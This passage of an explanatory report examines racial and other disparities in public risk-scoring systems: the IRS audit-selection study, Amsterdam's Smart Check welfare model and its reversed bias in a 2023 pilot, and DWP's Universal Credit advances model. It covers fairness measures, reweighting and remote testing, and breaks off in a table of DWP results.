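### Two estimates that bracket the true gap

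The researchers estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The probabilistic estimator divides each return between the groups, so a return with an 80 per cent probability of coming from a Black taxpayer counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. The linear estimator fits a straight line through the audit rates at each probability and takes the difference between the line's audit rates at probabilities of 0 and 1.

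Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 taxpayers each, and a tester knows only their racial make-up and the bottom row of this table:

| Audit rate | Neighbourhood X (80% Black) | Neighbourhood Y (20% Black) |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 4% | 3% |
| Other residents | 2% | 1% |
| All residents | 3.6% | 1.4% |

The true audit rates are 3.8 per cent for Black residents and 1.2 per cent for others, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. The probabilistic estimator gives 1.3 points, which is too low because it applies the same audit rate to everyone in a neighbourhood and so misses the difference between Black and other residents there. The linear estimator gives 3.7 points, which is too high because it attributes the whole difference between the neighbourhoods to race, although residents of X face more audits than residents of Y whatever their race.

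In general, let Y be 1 for an audited taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, let B be 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, and let b be the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. With large samples,

probabilistic estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The true gap lies between the two estimates if both covariances are positive. The covariances are positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more among people with the same estimated probability, and audits people with a higher estimated probability more among those of the same race. If both covariances are negative, the true gap still lies between the estimates, but the upper and lower bounds swap. If the covariances have opposite signs, both estimates are on the same side of the true gap. The estimated probabilities also have to be calibrated.

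To check these conditions using taxpayers whose race was on record, the researchers matched about 2.5 million voter records from North Carolina, which asks for race at registration, to tax returns by name and address. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. For non-claimants, the second was too close to zero to determine its sign. When the researchers weighted the North Carolina sample to resemble the country, the gap based on recorded race was 1.28 points for all taxpayers and 2.39 points for claimants, both within the national bounds in the next table. For non-claimants, the gap was 0.27 points, above the upper estimate.

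Registered voters who can be matched to a tax return are not a random sample of taxpayers, even after weighting. But voter records from six other states gave similar results.

### The size of the disparity

The main analysis covered about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

| Taxpayers | Estimator | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate | Gap in points | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
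| All | Probabilistic | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| All | Linear | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 | 4.7 |
| EITC claimants | Probabilistic | 2.99% | 1.04% | 1.95 | 2.9 |
| EITC claimants | Linear | 3.73% | 0.85% | 2.89 | 4.4 |
| Non-claimants | Probabilistic | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| Non-claimants | Linear | 0.47% | 0.29% | 0.18 | 1.6 |

The researchers found similar disparities in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

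Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than other people. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that this accounts for only 20 to 21 per cent of the racial gap in audit rates, although some earlier writers had suggested it as the explanation. They attribute another 70 to 73 per cent to unequal audit rates among EITC claimants, but other reasonable methods of dividing up the gap put this share anywhere from 32 to 83 per cent. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed children, where the Black audit rate was more than four percentage points higher.

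### Selective labels and the random audits

A higher audit rate for Black claimants could be justified if they underreported more tax. Ordinary audits cannot show whether they do, because the IRS learns the correct tax only for the returns it chose to check, a problem known as selective labels. These audits are also poor evidence of whether a different selection rule would work better, since many of the returns selected under that rule have not been audited.

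The IRS also audits a random sample of returns each year, checking them almost line by line, to measure how much tax people underreport. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. Because the sample is random, it includes returns the IRS's usual system would not have selected.

Combining the random and ordinary audits gives the audit rate for people who underreported by a similar amount. For Black claimants, it is

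Black audit rate × (share of audited Black claimants with that amount ÷ share of all Black claimants with that amount).

The first share comes from the ordinary audits and the second from the random audits. If the overall rate were 3 per cent, and the shares were 20 and 10 per cent, the IRS would have audited 6 per cent of the Black claimants who underreported by that amount. The researchers made this calculation for each group and found that Black claimants had the higher audit rate at every level of underreporting. Black claimants tended to underreport more, but this did not explain the whole gap. Ordinary audits check fewer items than random ones, which could distort the comparison if they miss more underreporting in one group than in the other.

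### What the audits look for

The IRS uses the Dependent Database to find people who claim credits they are not entitled to. It could instead look for the largest total underreporting, including hidden income. The researchers simulated both approaches on the randomly audited claimants, selecting 1.45 per cent of them each time to match the actual audit rate. They trained models to predict the amounts of wrongly claimed credits and total underreporting, and also calculated whom each approach would select if the true amounts were known.

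| Selection rule | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate | Underreporting found per year | Audit cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 2014 audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| Credit overclaims, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
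| Total underreporting, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

Predicting total underreporting instead of overclaimed credits would raise the amount audits find by nearly 80 per cent. It would also reverse the disparity, making non-Black claimants 3.8 times as likely to face an audit as Black claimants. The IRS would collect less than auditors say people owe, because appeals would reduce some bills and some debts would go unpaid.

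The two targets lead auditors to different mistakes. Credits depend heavily on children, and about 27 per cent of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16 per cent of other claimants. Lower marriage rates among Black Americans are probably one reason, because an unmarried person often cannot claim a partner's child, even one they help support. The largest total underreporting, by contrast, comes mostly from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately non-Black.

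The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so the evidence that the method's target causes the disparity is indirect, though still fairly strong. The simulated credit model produced a gap of 1.75 points, close to the actual 1.96, and official documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding ineligible credit claims.

A model can also predict either the chance of an error or its expected size. A return with a 90 per cent chance of a $200 error has an expected error of $180, while one with a 20 per cent chance of a $20,000 error has an expected error of $4,000. The first ranks higher by chance and the second by dollars. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) examined how this choice affects the distribution of audits by income. Its effect by race was inconsistent. Ranking by the chance of an error of at least $100 raised the Black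 audit rate relative to the non-Black rate when the target was total underreporting, but lowered it when the target was overclaimed credits. The choice between chance and dollars therefore does not explain the disparity in the actual audits.

Prediction errors probably explain part of the disparity. A perfect search for overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 points, well below the actual gap. One possible source of error is the birth records the IRS uses to check whether claimants are related to the children they claim. The father's details were missing for 54 per cent of children on Black claimants' returns and 37 per cent of those on other claimants' returns, so the IRS is less able to use the records to confirm that a Black father is eligible. When the researchers removed six inputs with very uneven racial distributions from their simulated model, the disparity fell substantially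 with little loss of performance.

Congress's audit office, GAO, found another weakness in how the IRS judges its audits (*Tax Enforcement*, April 2024). The main measure is the share of audits that end with no change to the tax, but an audit counts as a successful "change" even if the taxpayer just fails to reply. IRS research found that failing to reply is more common among Black taxpayers. Because the IRS plans new audits partly from past results, it may keep selecting people who are unlikely to answer letters, whether or not they owe anything.

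The main practical obstacle to changing the target is cost. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in staff time, against $23 for other claimants. If the IRS changed the target but did the same number of audits, the share of audits involving claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 per cent. The extra underreporting found would far exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed number of trained auditors would have to do fewer audits.

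### The health-care score that predicted cost

The best-known case of a badly chosen prediction target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a score that helped to select patients for extra care. The score used the predicted cost of a patient's treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

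Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those whose scores qualified them automatically for the programme. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' recorded illnesses, which a real score would have to predict, so a replacement model might raise the share by less.

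The tax case is harder to judge than the use of cost to measure illness. Few people would defend cost as the right measure, but overclaimed credits do lose the government money, and an agency can reasonably want to stop them. However, Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize them over other underreporting.

### Objections to estimating race

The estimates are too unreliable to establish any one person's race, but they can still be useful for measuring a group. The bigger risk is that their errors are related to audits in a way the North Carolina check did not reveal. Without the assumptions about the covariances, the available bounds are too wide to show which group the IRS audits more. Allowing for uncertainty in the name and neighbourhood data also widens the 95 per cent interval for the probabilistic estimate from 0.81–0.82 points to 0.73–0.91. The method may work less well for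 some groups, and the study counts Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black.

Asking taxpayers their race would avoid many of these errors, but only if enough people answered, and low response rates to equality questions have been a problem in Britain. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), which uses another method to study tax relief on mortgage interest, notes that the Treasury's tax analysts have already used estimates of race to compare how racial groups use several deductions.

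Privacy is a stronger objection, because estimating race requires names and addresses, and linking the estimates to tax returns creates a sensitive file even if no one stated their race. In the audit study, Treasury economists handled the steps that needed names and gave the rest of the team anonymous results. They matched voter records in a separate, secured environment and excluded data on party and voting. EU law allows the use of sensitive data to test for bias only under strict conditions.

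Such safeguards depend on the agency that holds the data. In August 2025 the IRS disclosed tens of thousands of taxpayer records to the immigration enforcement agency ICE, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *ICE and IRS reach agreement to share taxpayer information* (2025). A federal judge blocked further sharing in November and wrote that the agreement was probably unlawful. People who fear this kind of use have reason to object to a file containing estimates of their race, even if it was made to detect discrimination. Keeping only group totals after a test would reduce the risk but make the result harder for others to check.

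Some critics object to the purpose of the testing. Blaze Media's *IRS accused of targeting white, Asian, mixed-race taxpayers with audits* reports a claim by the conservative group America First Legal that the Biden administration meant to change the audit algorithms to target those groups. The reforms that Elzayn and colleagues simulated do not give the model anyone's race, but they would shift audits towards non-Black claimants. An agency that adopted them for that reason might face the constitutional argument that the Department of Justice now makes against disparate-impact rules. The reforms would be easier to defend as a way to find more unpaid tax.

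### What the IRS has changed

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023, four months after the study first appeared as a working paper. The agency then cut the number of EITC audits it opened from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024. These figures come from *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

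Fewer audits burden fewer people, but they do not by themselves make selection more equal. If the IRS audited half as many claimants in each group, the gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be about three times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

Other changes could affect whom the IRS selects for audit. In 2024 it introduced a new scoring model within the Dependent Database and worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing information about parents. The records improved considerably for mothers, but many fathers' details were still missing, especially those of Black and Hispanic fathers. The agency also planned to pilot two machine-learning models. One, in a pilot that began in August 2024, selects claimants for postal audits of their business expenses, following the study's finding about total underreporting. The other would be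 tested against the Dependent Database at finding ineligible credit claims.

When TIGTA reported in May 2025, neither pilot had produced results, and the IRS said it was too early to publish its preliminary racial analysis of the new scoring model. The IRS planned to estimate race with the same name-and-neighbourhood method once most of the audits had closed. But it had set no target for reducing the disparity, so TIGTA warned that the IRS would be unable to tell whether its changes had worked. The IRS agreed to define measures and monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

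By then the Treasury had lost staff who might have pressed for this work. In January 2025 the Trump administration put on leave the Treasury Equity Hub, a team that studied how the department's policies affected different groups. The administration's order ending federal diversity programmes probably stalled efforts to fix the audit bias, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025).

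The IRS as a whole also lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025 (Williamson and Chen, 2026, *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*) and opened over 120,000 fewer audits than the year before (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*). GAO reports that Congress has withdrawn or blocked about two-thirds of the extra money it gave the agency in 2022. These losses make it harder to switch to complex business audits, which need more staff time and training than checking by post whether a taxpayer can claim a child. Hood (2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fell mainly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers in September 2026.

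## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a corrected model whose bias reversed in use

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, before using it on live applications, whereas the IRS had used its audit software for years before outside researchers measured the racial disparity. The tests showed bias against migrants, which the city's data scientists corrected. But in a 2023 trial on live applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and the city stopped the project.

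Few welfare agencies had tested their models as thoroughly as Amsterdam. Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its risk score flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French family benefits agency, CNAF, had never audited its model for bias. Both admitted this to Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that published *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Yet Rotterdam had investigated thousands of people with high scores since 2018 and stopped the benefits of hundreds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

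The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that Rotterdam reviewed its model's variables for discrimination, although the city's audit office wanted better records of the review. CNAF's model left out gender and nationality from the start. But checking a model's inputs cannot show whom it flags. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that journalists tested Rotterdam's model and found it biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

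### What Smart Check did

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may refer it to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid must repay the money.

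The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns how each input affects the score and adds up the effects, so staff can see what raised a particular score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, an investigator then checked whether the flag was justified, a colleague carried out any full investigation, and a third official made the decision.

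Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than 50 per cent of the training cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of people in their ordinary work. This label recorded a judgement by staff, not a finding of fraud, and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### One model judged by four measures

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model:

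| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by selection rate, false positive rate and false positive share, and on each measure the ratio between the two groups is above the four-fifths rule's limit of 1.25. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken, so someone who looked only at the flagged cases would have concluded the opposite.

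The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups because it wanted to spread the harm of unjustified investigations evenly. It rejected the share of wrong flags because it thought this measured the model's efficiency and showed too little about the overall effect on vulnerable groups. The city could also calculate the false positive share without investigating unflagged applications.

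However, when base rates differ, equalising the false positive share does not equalise the false positive rate. The table's figures imply that 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in the test were worth investigating. If the false positive share had been 14 per cent in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant who was not worth investigating would have had a 35 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch one. The difference almost disappears when few applicants are worth investigating. With base rates of 7 and 5 per cent, both chances would be about 15 per cent.

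### How the city corrected the model

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

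The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes the standard method. For each combination of group and label, developers calculate the weight by dividing the number of cases expected if group and label were unrelated by the number observed.

Suppose the training data contain 400 people with a non-Western nationality and 600 with a Western one, and staff labelled half of the 1,000 as worth investigating. If nationality and label were unrelated, half of each group would have that label.

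| Nationality and label | Observed cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |
| Western, worth investigating | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |

The developers then retrain the model, counting a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.25 as one and a quarter ordinary mistakes. In the weighted data, half of each group is worth investigating, so inputs that merely indicate someone's nationality are less useful for prediction. The inputs and labels do not change. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions as in this example.

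Reweighting is meant to remove any link between nationality and label, whether it came from prejudiced caseworkers or from a real difference between applicants. It does not directly control the false positive share, so developers have to measure that again afterwards. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that reweighting can make a model less stable.

In Amsterdam's tests, the correction gave people with Western and non-Western nationalities almost the same false positive share, the measure the city had chosen. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

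But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. That overstates the conflict theorem, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Reweighting, however, gives the model no new information that could make it more accurate.

The model was already more likely to flag full-time parents with nothing wrong in their applications than people without children, and reweighting widened the difference. Changing the weights can alter the effect of every input, including those, such as housing, that may be related to having children. The city had not noticed the problem because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

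### The pilot of 2023

According to Lighthouse Reports, the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives April as the starting month. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants. Both biases were the reverse of those found in the first model's test.

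The city had also hoped for fewer investigations, but the number rose. Investigations were about as likely to find something as under the old process. The city's research site gives a more favourable account, in which the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Part of the disagreement may come from what each side counted. If the hit rate improved slightly while the number of flags rose, a smaller share of the flags would be wrong but more people would face a needless investigation.

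In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed with his decision the following April.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

One likely cause is that the live applications differed from the city's training and test cases. Such a distribution shift can create a disparity even if the model treats similar applications exactly as before. Suppose the model wrongly flags 20 per cent of people with several recorded addresses and 5 per cent of everyone else, whatever their nationality.

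| | People with several addresses | False positive share |
|---|---|---|
| Test, Dutch | 50% | 12.5% |
| Test, non-Dutch | 50% | 12.5% |
| Live use, Dutch | 60% | 14% |
| Live use, non-Dutch | 40% | 11% |

In the test, the groups are wrongly flagged at equal rates, but in live use Dutch applicants are 1.27 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Amsterdam faced a real risk of such a shift because its training data came from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. If caseworkers had been quicker to refer one group, the people investigated from that group would have been either less typical or more typical of all its applicants. Reweighting could then have overcorrected, because the disparity it removed was found in past investigations and might have been smaller among ordinary applicants.

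The training data certainly had the wrong base rate, which affects what a score means. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If half the training cases were worth investigating, the odds before considering any inputs were 1. If only 7 per cent of live applications were worth investigating, the corresponding odds in the pilot were 0.07/0.93, or 0.075. Provided the inputs were as informative as before, an application that scored 0.56 in the pilot had odds of 1.27 × 0.075, or 0.096, a probability of about 9 per cent. To flag only applications with a true probability of at least 56 per cent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

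This would explain why the model flagged so many people, although the 7 per cent is the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true base rate may have been different. The pilot's hit rate was also close to the old process's, which suggests a less extreme mismatch. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess flags by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal harder to explain. A badly chosen threshold could reverse the disparity only if the groups' scores were distributed quite differently, for example if many Dutch applicants whose applications had nothing wrong scored just above 0.56.

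The labels may also have been inconsistent. In both the pilot and the earlier test, the official who checked a flag judged whether it was a mistake. Suppose the model flags 20 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants and 20 of every 100 Dutch applicants, and officials uphold 12 of the flags in the first group but only 10 in the second. The false positive shares are then 8 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 10 per cent for Dutch applicants, even if the flagged applications were equally suspicious. The pilot found the same pattern as the city's test of its caseworkers, with more mistaken flags for women and Dutch nationals. Perhaps officials were more willing to clear these groups, which would have made both processes look biased against them. The city could have checked by asking a second official to judge the same files without seeing the applicant's sex or nationality.

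Finally, the disparity between women and men may have been due to chance. Lighthouse Reports' article gives the ratio of 1.22 without a confidence interval, but a rough estimate is possible. If half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, the 95 per cent interval would run from 0.92 to 1.61. With the same ratio, the interval would exclude 1 only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about 18 per cent of the men. The ratio is also within the four-fifths limit. Small samples also make the successful test before the pilot less convincing.

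The wrong threshold is a good explanation for the extra investigations, but the evidence for what caused the bias to reverse is much weaker. Shift, inconsistent labels and chance may all have contributed. A city that monitored only the model's accuracy might have missed the reversal. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), some automatic methods of detecting shift monitor only accuracy, while others also monitor fairness.

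### Testing by remote query

Independent tests of public systems in live use are still rare, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, points out. In Rotterdam, journalists had obtained the training data, the model file and the code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. In response to a January 2023 records request, Amsterdam handed over its code and documentation, and it also shared several versions of the model. With these, the journalists could invent an applicant and see what score the model gave. But European data protection law prevented the city from sharing real applicants' records, so the journalists could not measure error rates.

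Journalists wrote the tests, city officials ran them on the real records, and the city sent back only totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first arrangement of its kind that Lighthouse Reports knows of. The totals gave the number of true and false positives and negatives for each group, defined by sex, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. They covered the model before and after reweighting, on the training and test data, the earlier applications and the pilot.

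The journalists could therefore calculate measures other than the one the city had chosen. They could also look at groups the city had ignored, which is how they discovered the disparity for parents. But the totals covered only one characteristic at a time, so the journalists could not tell how the model treated migrant women, for example.

The method also relies on trusting the city, which could have returned wrong or even invented numbers. The journalists saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. But the city could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall findings were the same. Having an independent official watch the tests run, or repeat some of them, would reduce the need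 for trust.

Remote testing also requires the public body to cooperate. Amsterdam had built Smart Check itself, so no supplier could object, but for systems it buys, the city depends on its procurement clauses. In earlier investigations, Lighthouse Reports fought for over a year to obtain similar material from other agencies.

### Whether the city should have continued

In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to stop. It objected to variables such as year of birth and considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other inputs but went ahead, with the approval of the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte.

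Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought no technical correction could make the project acceptable. Before the pilot, he warned that correcting for nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that this bias would be hard to detect. In November 2023 he recommended stopping, because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

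Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. He accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. If the pilot handled 1,600 applications in three months, a year would bring about 6,400. Assuming the same rates as before, the interval for the sex disparity would then narrow to between 1.06 and 1.40, but the model would have wrongly flagged about 700 people. The city could have avoided most of that harm by running the model in the background while caseworkers continued to decide whom to investigate, but other staff would then have had to check the model's flags.

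Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own tests had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, but did not think this justified using the model. The comparison with caseworkers is important, but the pilot gave the city little basis for preferring the model. The model had not found errors more efficiently than the caseworkers, and Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could no longer compare the two processes once Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' screening.

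The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The projected saving was €2.4 million a year. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague how else the city could have spent the money, for example on staff to contact residents in person.

### Later developments in the Netherlands and France

Amsterdam did not give up algorithms in general. In October 2023, the city's executive replied to a report by the city's audit office with *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). It argued that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. It promised clearer rules on which bias analyses to carry out, when and by whom, and said that high-risk algorithms would need its approval. But the policy adviser Harry Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI on welfare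 applications again. The city had also promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by then, according to the Pulitzer Center article.

Rotterdam suspended its model and looked for a better one. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Reexamining benefit recipients*, reports that developing a risk model that fits city policy is currently impossible.

CNAF went on to put a new model into use in January 2026, this time after studying bias first. In late 2025, a working group of its ethics committee discussed why some groups, such as single-parent families, were overrepresented among people with high scores, and what the agency should monitor once the model was in use. According to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, an internal study from 2025 acknowledged that the algorithm had discriminatory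 effects. The group submitted the study as evidence in a case against CNAF before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. CNAF published the new model's source code on 15 January 2026, but five days later it was still defending the secrecy of its current code in court, as La Quadrature du Net pointed out in its reply.

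## Universal Credit advances: a government department tests its own model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), like Amsterdam, tested its own fraud model and found large disparities, but DWP kept using its model. The model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. In the year to March 2025, it flagged non-UK nationals at more than twice the rate for UK nationals, and people aged 55 to 65 at nearly three times the rate for people aged 35 to 44. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) nevertheless found only "minimal concerns of discrimination". It relied partly on a rule for interpreting the figures that can give a model a favourable rating even when it works badly for a group.

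### The model and the caseworker

An advance is a loan that supports a new claimant until the first regular payment. DWP paid 1.4 million of them in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Claimants once had to attend an appointment, where staff checked their circumstances before paying. After applications moved online, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported about 100,000 suspected frauds in 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million (Trendall, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, 2026). DWP responded with several controls, including the model.

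*Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in a government register of algorithms, describes a model trained on the outcomes of past advance requests to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent. If the model rates a request as high-risk, an employee reviews the available information before DWP pays any money, then approves or declines the advance. The employee does not see the risk rating or know that the model referred the case. Someone whose request is declined can make another, and DWP decides separately whether they are entitled to Universal Credit itself.

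Half of the applicants whom the model flags and a caseworker then approves are paid by the day after they apply. Applicants who pass without checks are typically paid the same day. The delay is a much lighter burden than an Amsterdam investigation or an IRS audit, although people who ask for an advance are often short of money. The median wait also doesn't show how long the slowest payments take, and it excludes honest applicants whom a caseworker wrongly refused.

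### How the analysis became public

DWP at first had no plans to publish details of the algorithms in its trials, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. Some early information came from the National Audit Office's reports on the department's accounts. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes a weekly fairness analysis.

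The first detailed results came out in 2024, when the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but that DWP had concluded there were "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

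Parliament was also scrutinising the department. The Public Accounts Committee's inquiry, *DWP Customer Service and Accounts 2023-24* (2024), led to a report in January 2025, and the government responded in May. DWP published its full assessment on 17 July. The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said the case illustrated why departments must be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning. The National Audit Office returned to the subject in October. Its *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) noted growing concern about the fairness and transparency of such models, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*.

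The register entry followed in December 2025. DWP withheld 17 fields, including those on the quantity of data and how staff collect and store it, saying that disclosure could help fraudsters. That is a reasonable ground for hiding the model's inputs. But DWP also withheld the number of requests the model flags, and it is much less obvious how knowing that would help a fraudster.

### The two ratios and the blind mix

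DWP analysed the advance requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025, keeping one at random for anyone who made several. For each group, it calculated the relative likelihood of referral, which compares selection rates, and the relative likelihood of correct referral, which compares hit rates. DWP counted a referral as correct if the caseworker refused the advance. The comparison group was always the largest one, such as UK nationals or people aged 35 to 44.

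DWP called a ratio "notable" if it fell outside the four-fifths rule's range of 0.80 to 1.25, and separately tested whether it differed significantly from 1. Using both checks is good practice, but the tables omit the underlying rates and confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how many people each disparity affects or how precise each ratio is.

Caseworkers also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, mixed with a random sample of high-risk ones. Since they don't know which is which, they can't defer to the model. The low-risk cases also show DWP some of the fraud the model misses.

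According to DWP, caseworkers found fraud 2.9 times as often among the model's high-risk cases as in the mix. The assessment says that the two samples are combined "in equal proportions", which probably means that DWP samples the same fraction of each kind of case, so that the mix resembles all the requests the model scores. The phrase cannot mean that half the mix is high-risk, because the mix's fraud rate would then be at least half the high-risk rate, and the ratio could not exceed 2.

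Even if the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection, the share of its flags that are mistaken depends on how common fraud is. Caseworkers might refuse 29 per cent of flagged requests if the average is 10 per cent, or 2.9 per cent if the average is 1 per cent. DWP estimates that fraud and error cost between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it advanced, or at most 7.5 per cent. If at most 7.5 per cent of requests were fraudulent, the hit rate was at most about 22 per cent, and at least about 78 per cent of flags were mistaken. This limit is rough because the estimate measures money instead of requests and covers only losses that remained after the checks.

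### The results

| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood of correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
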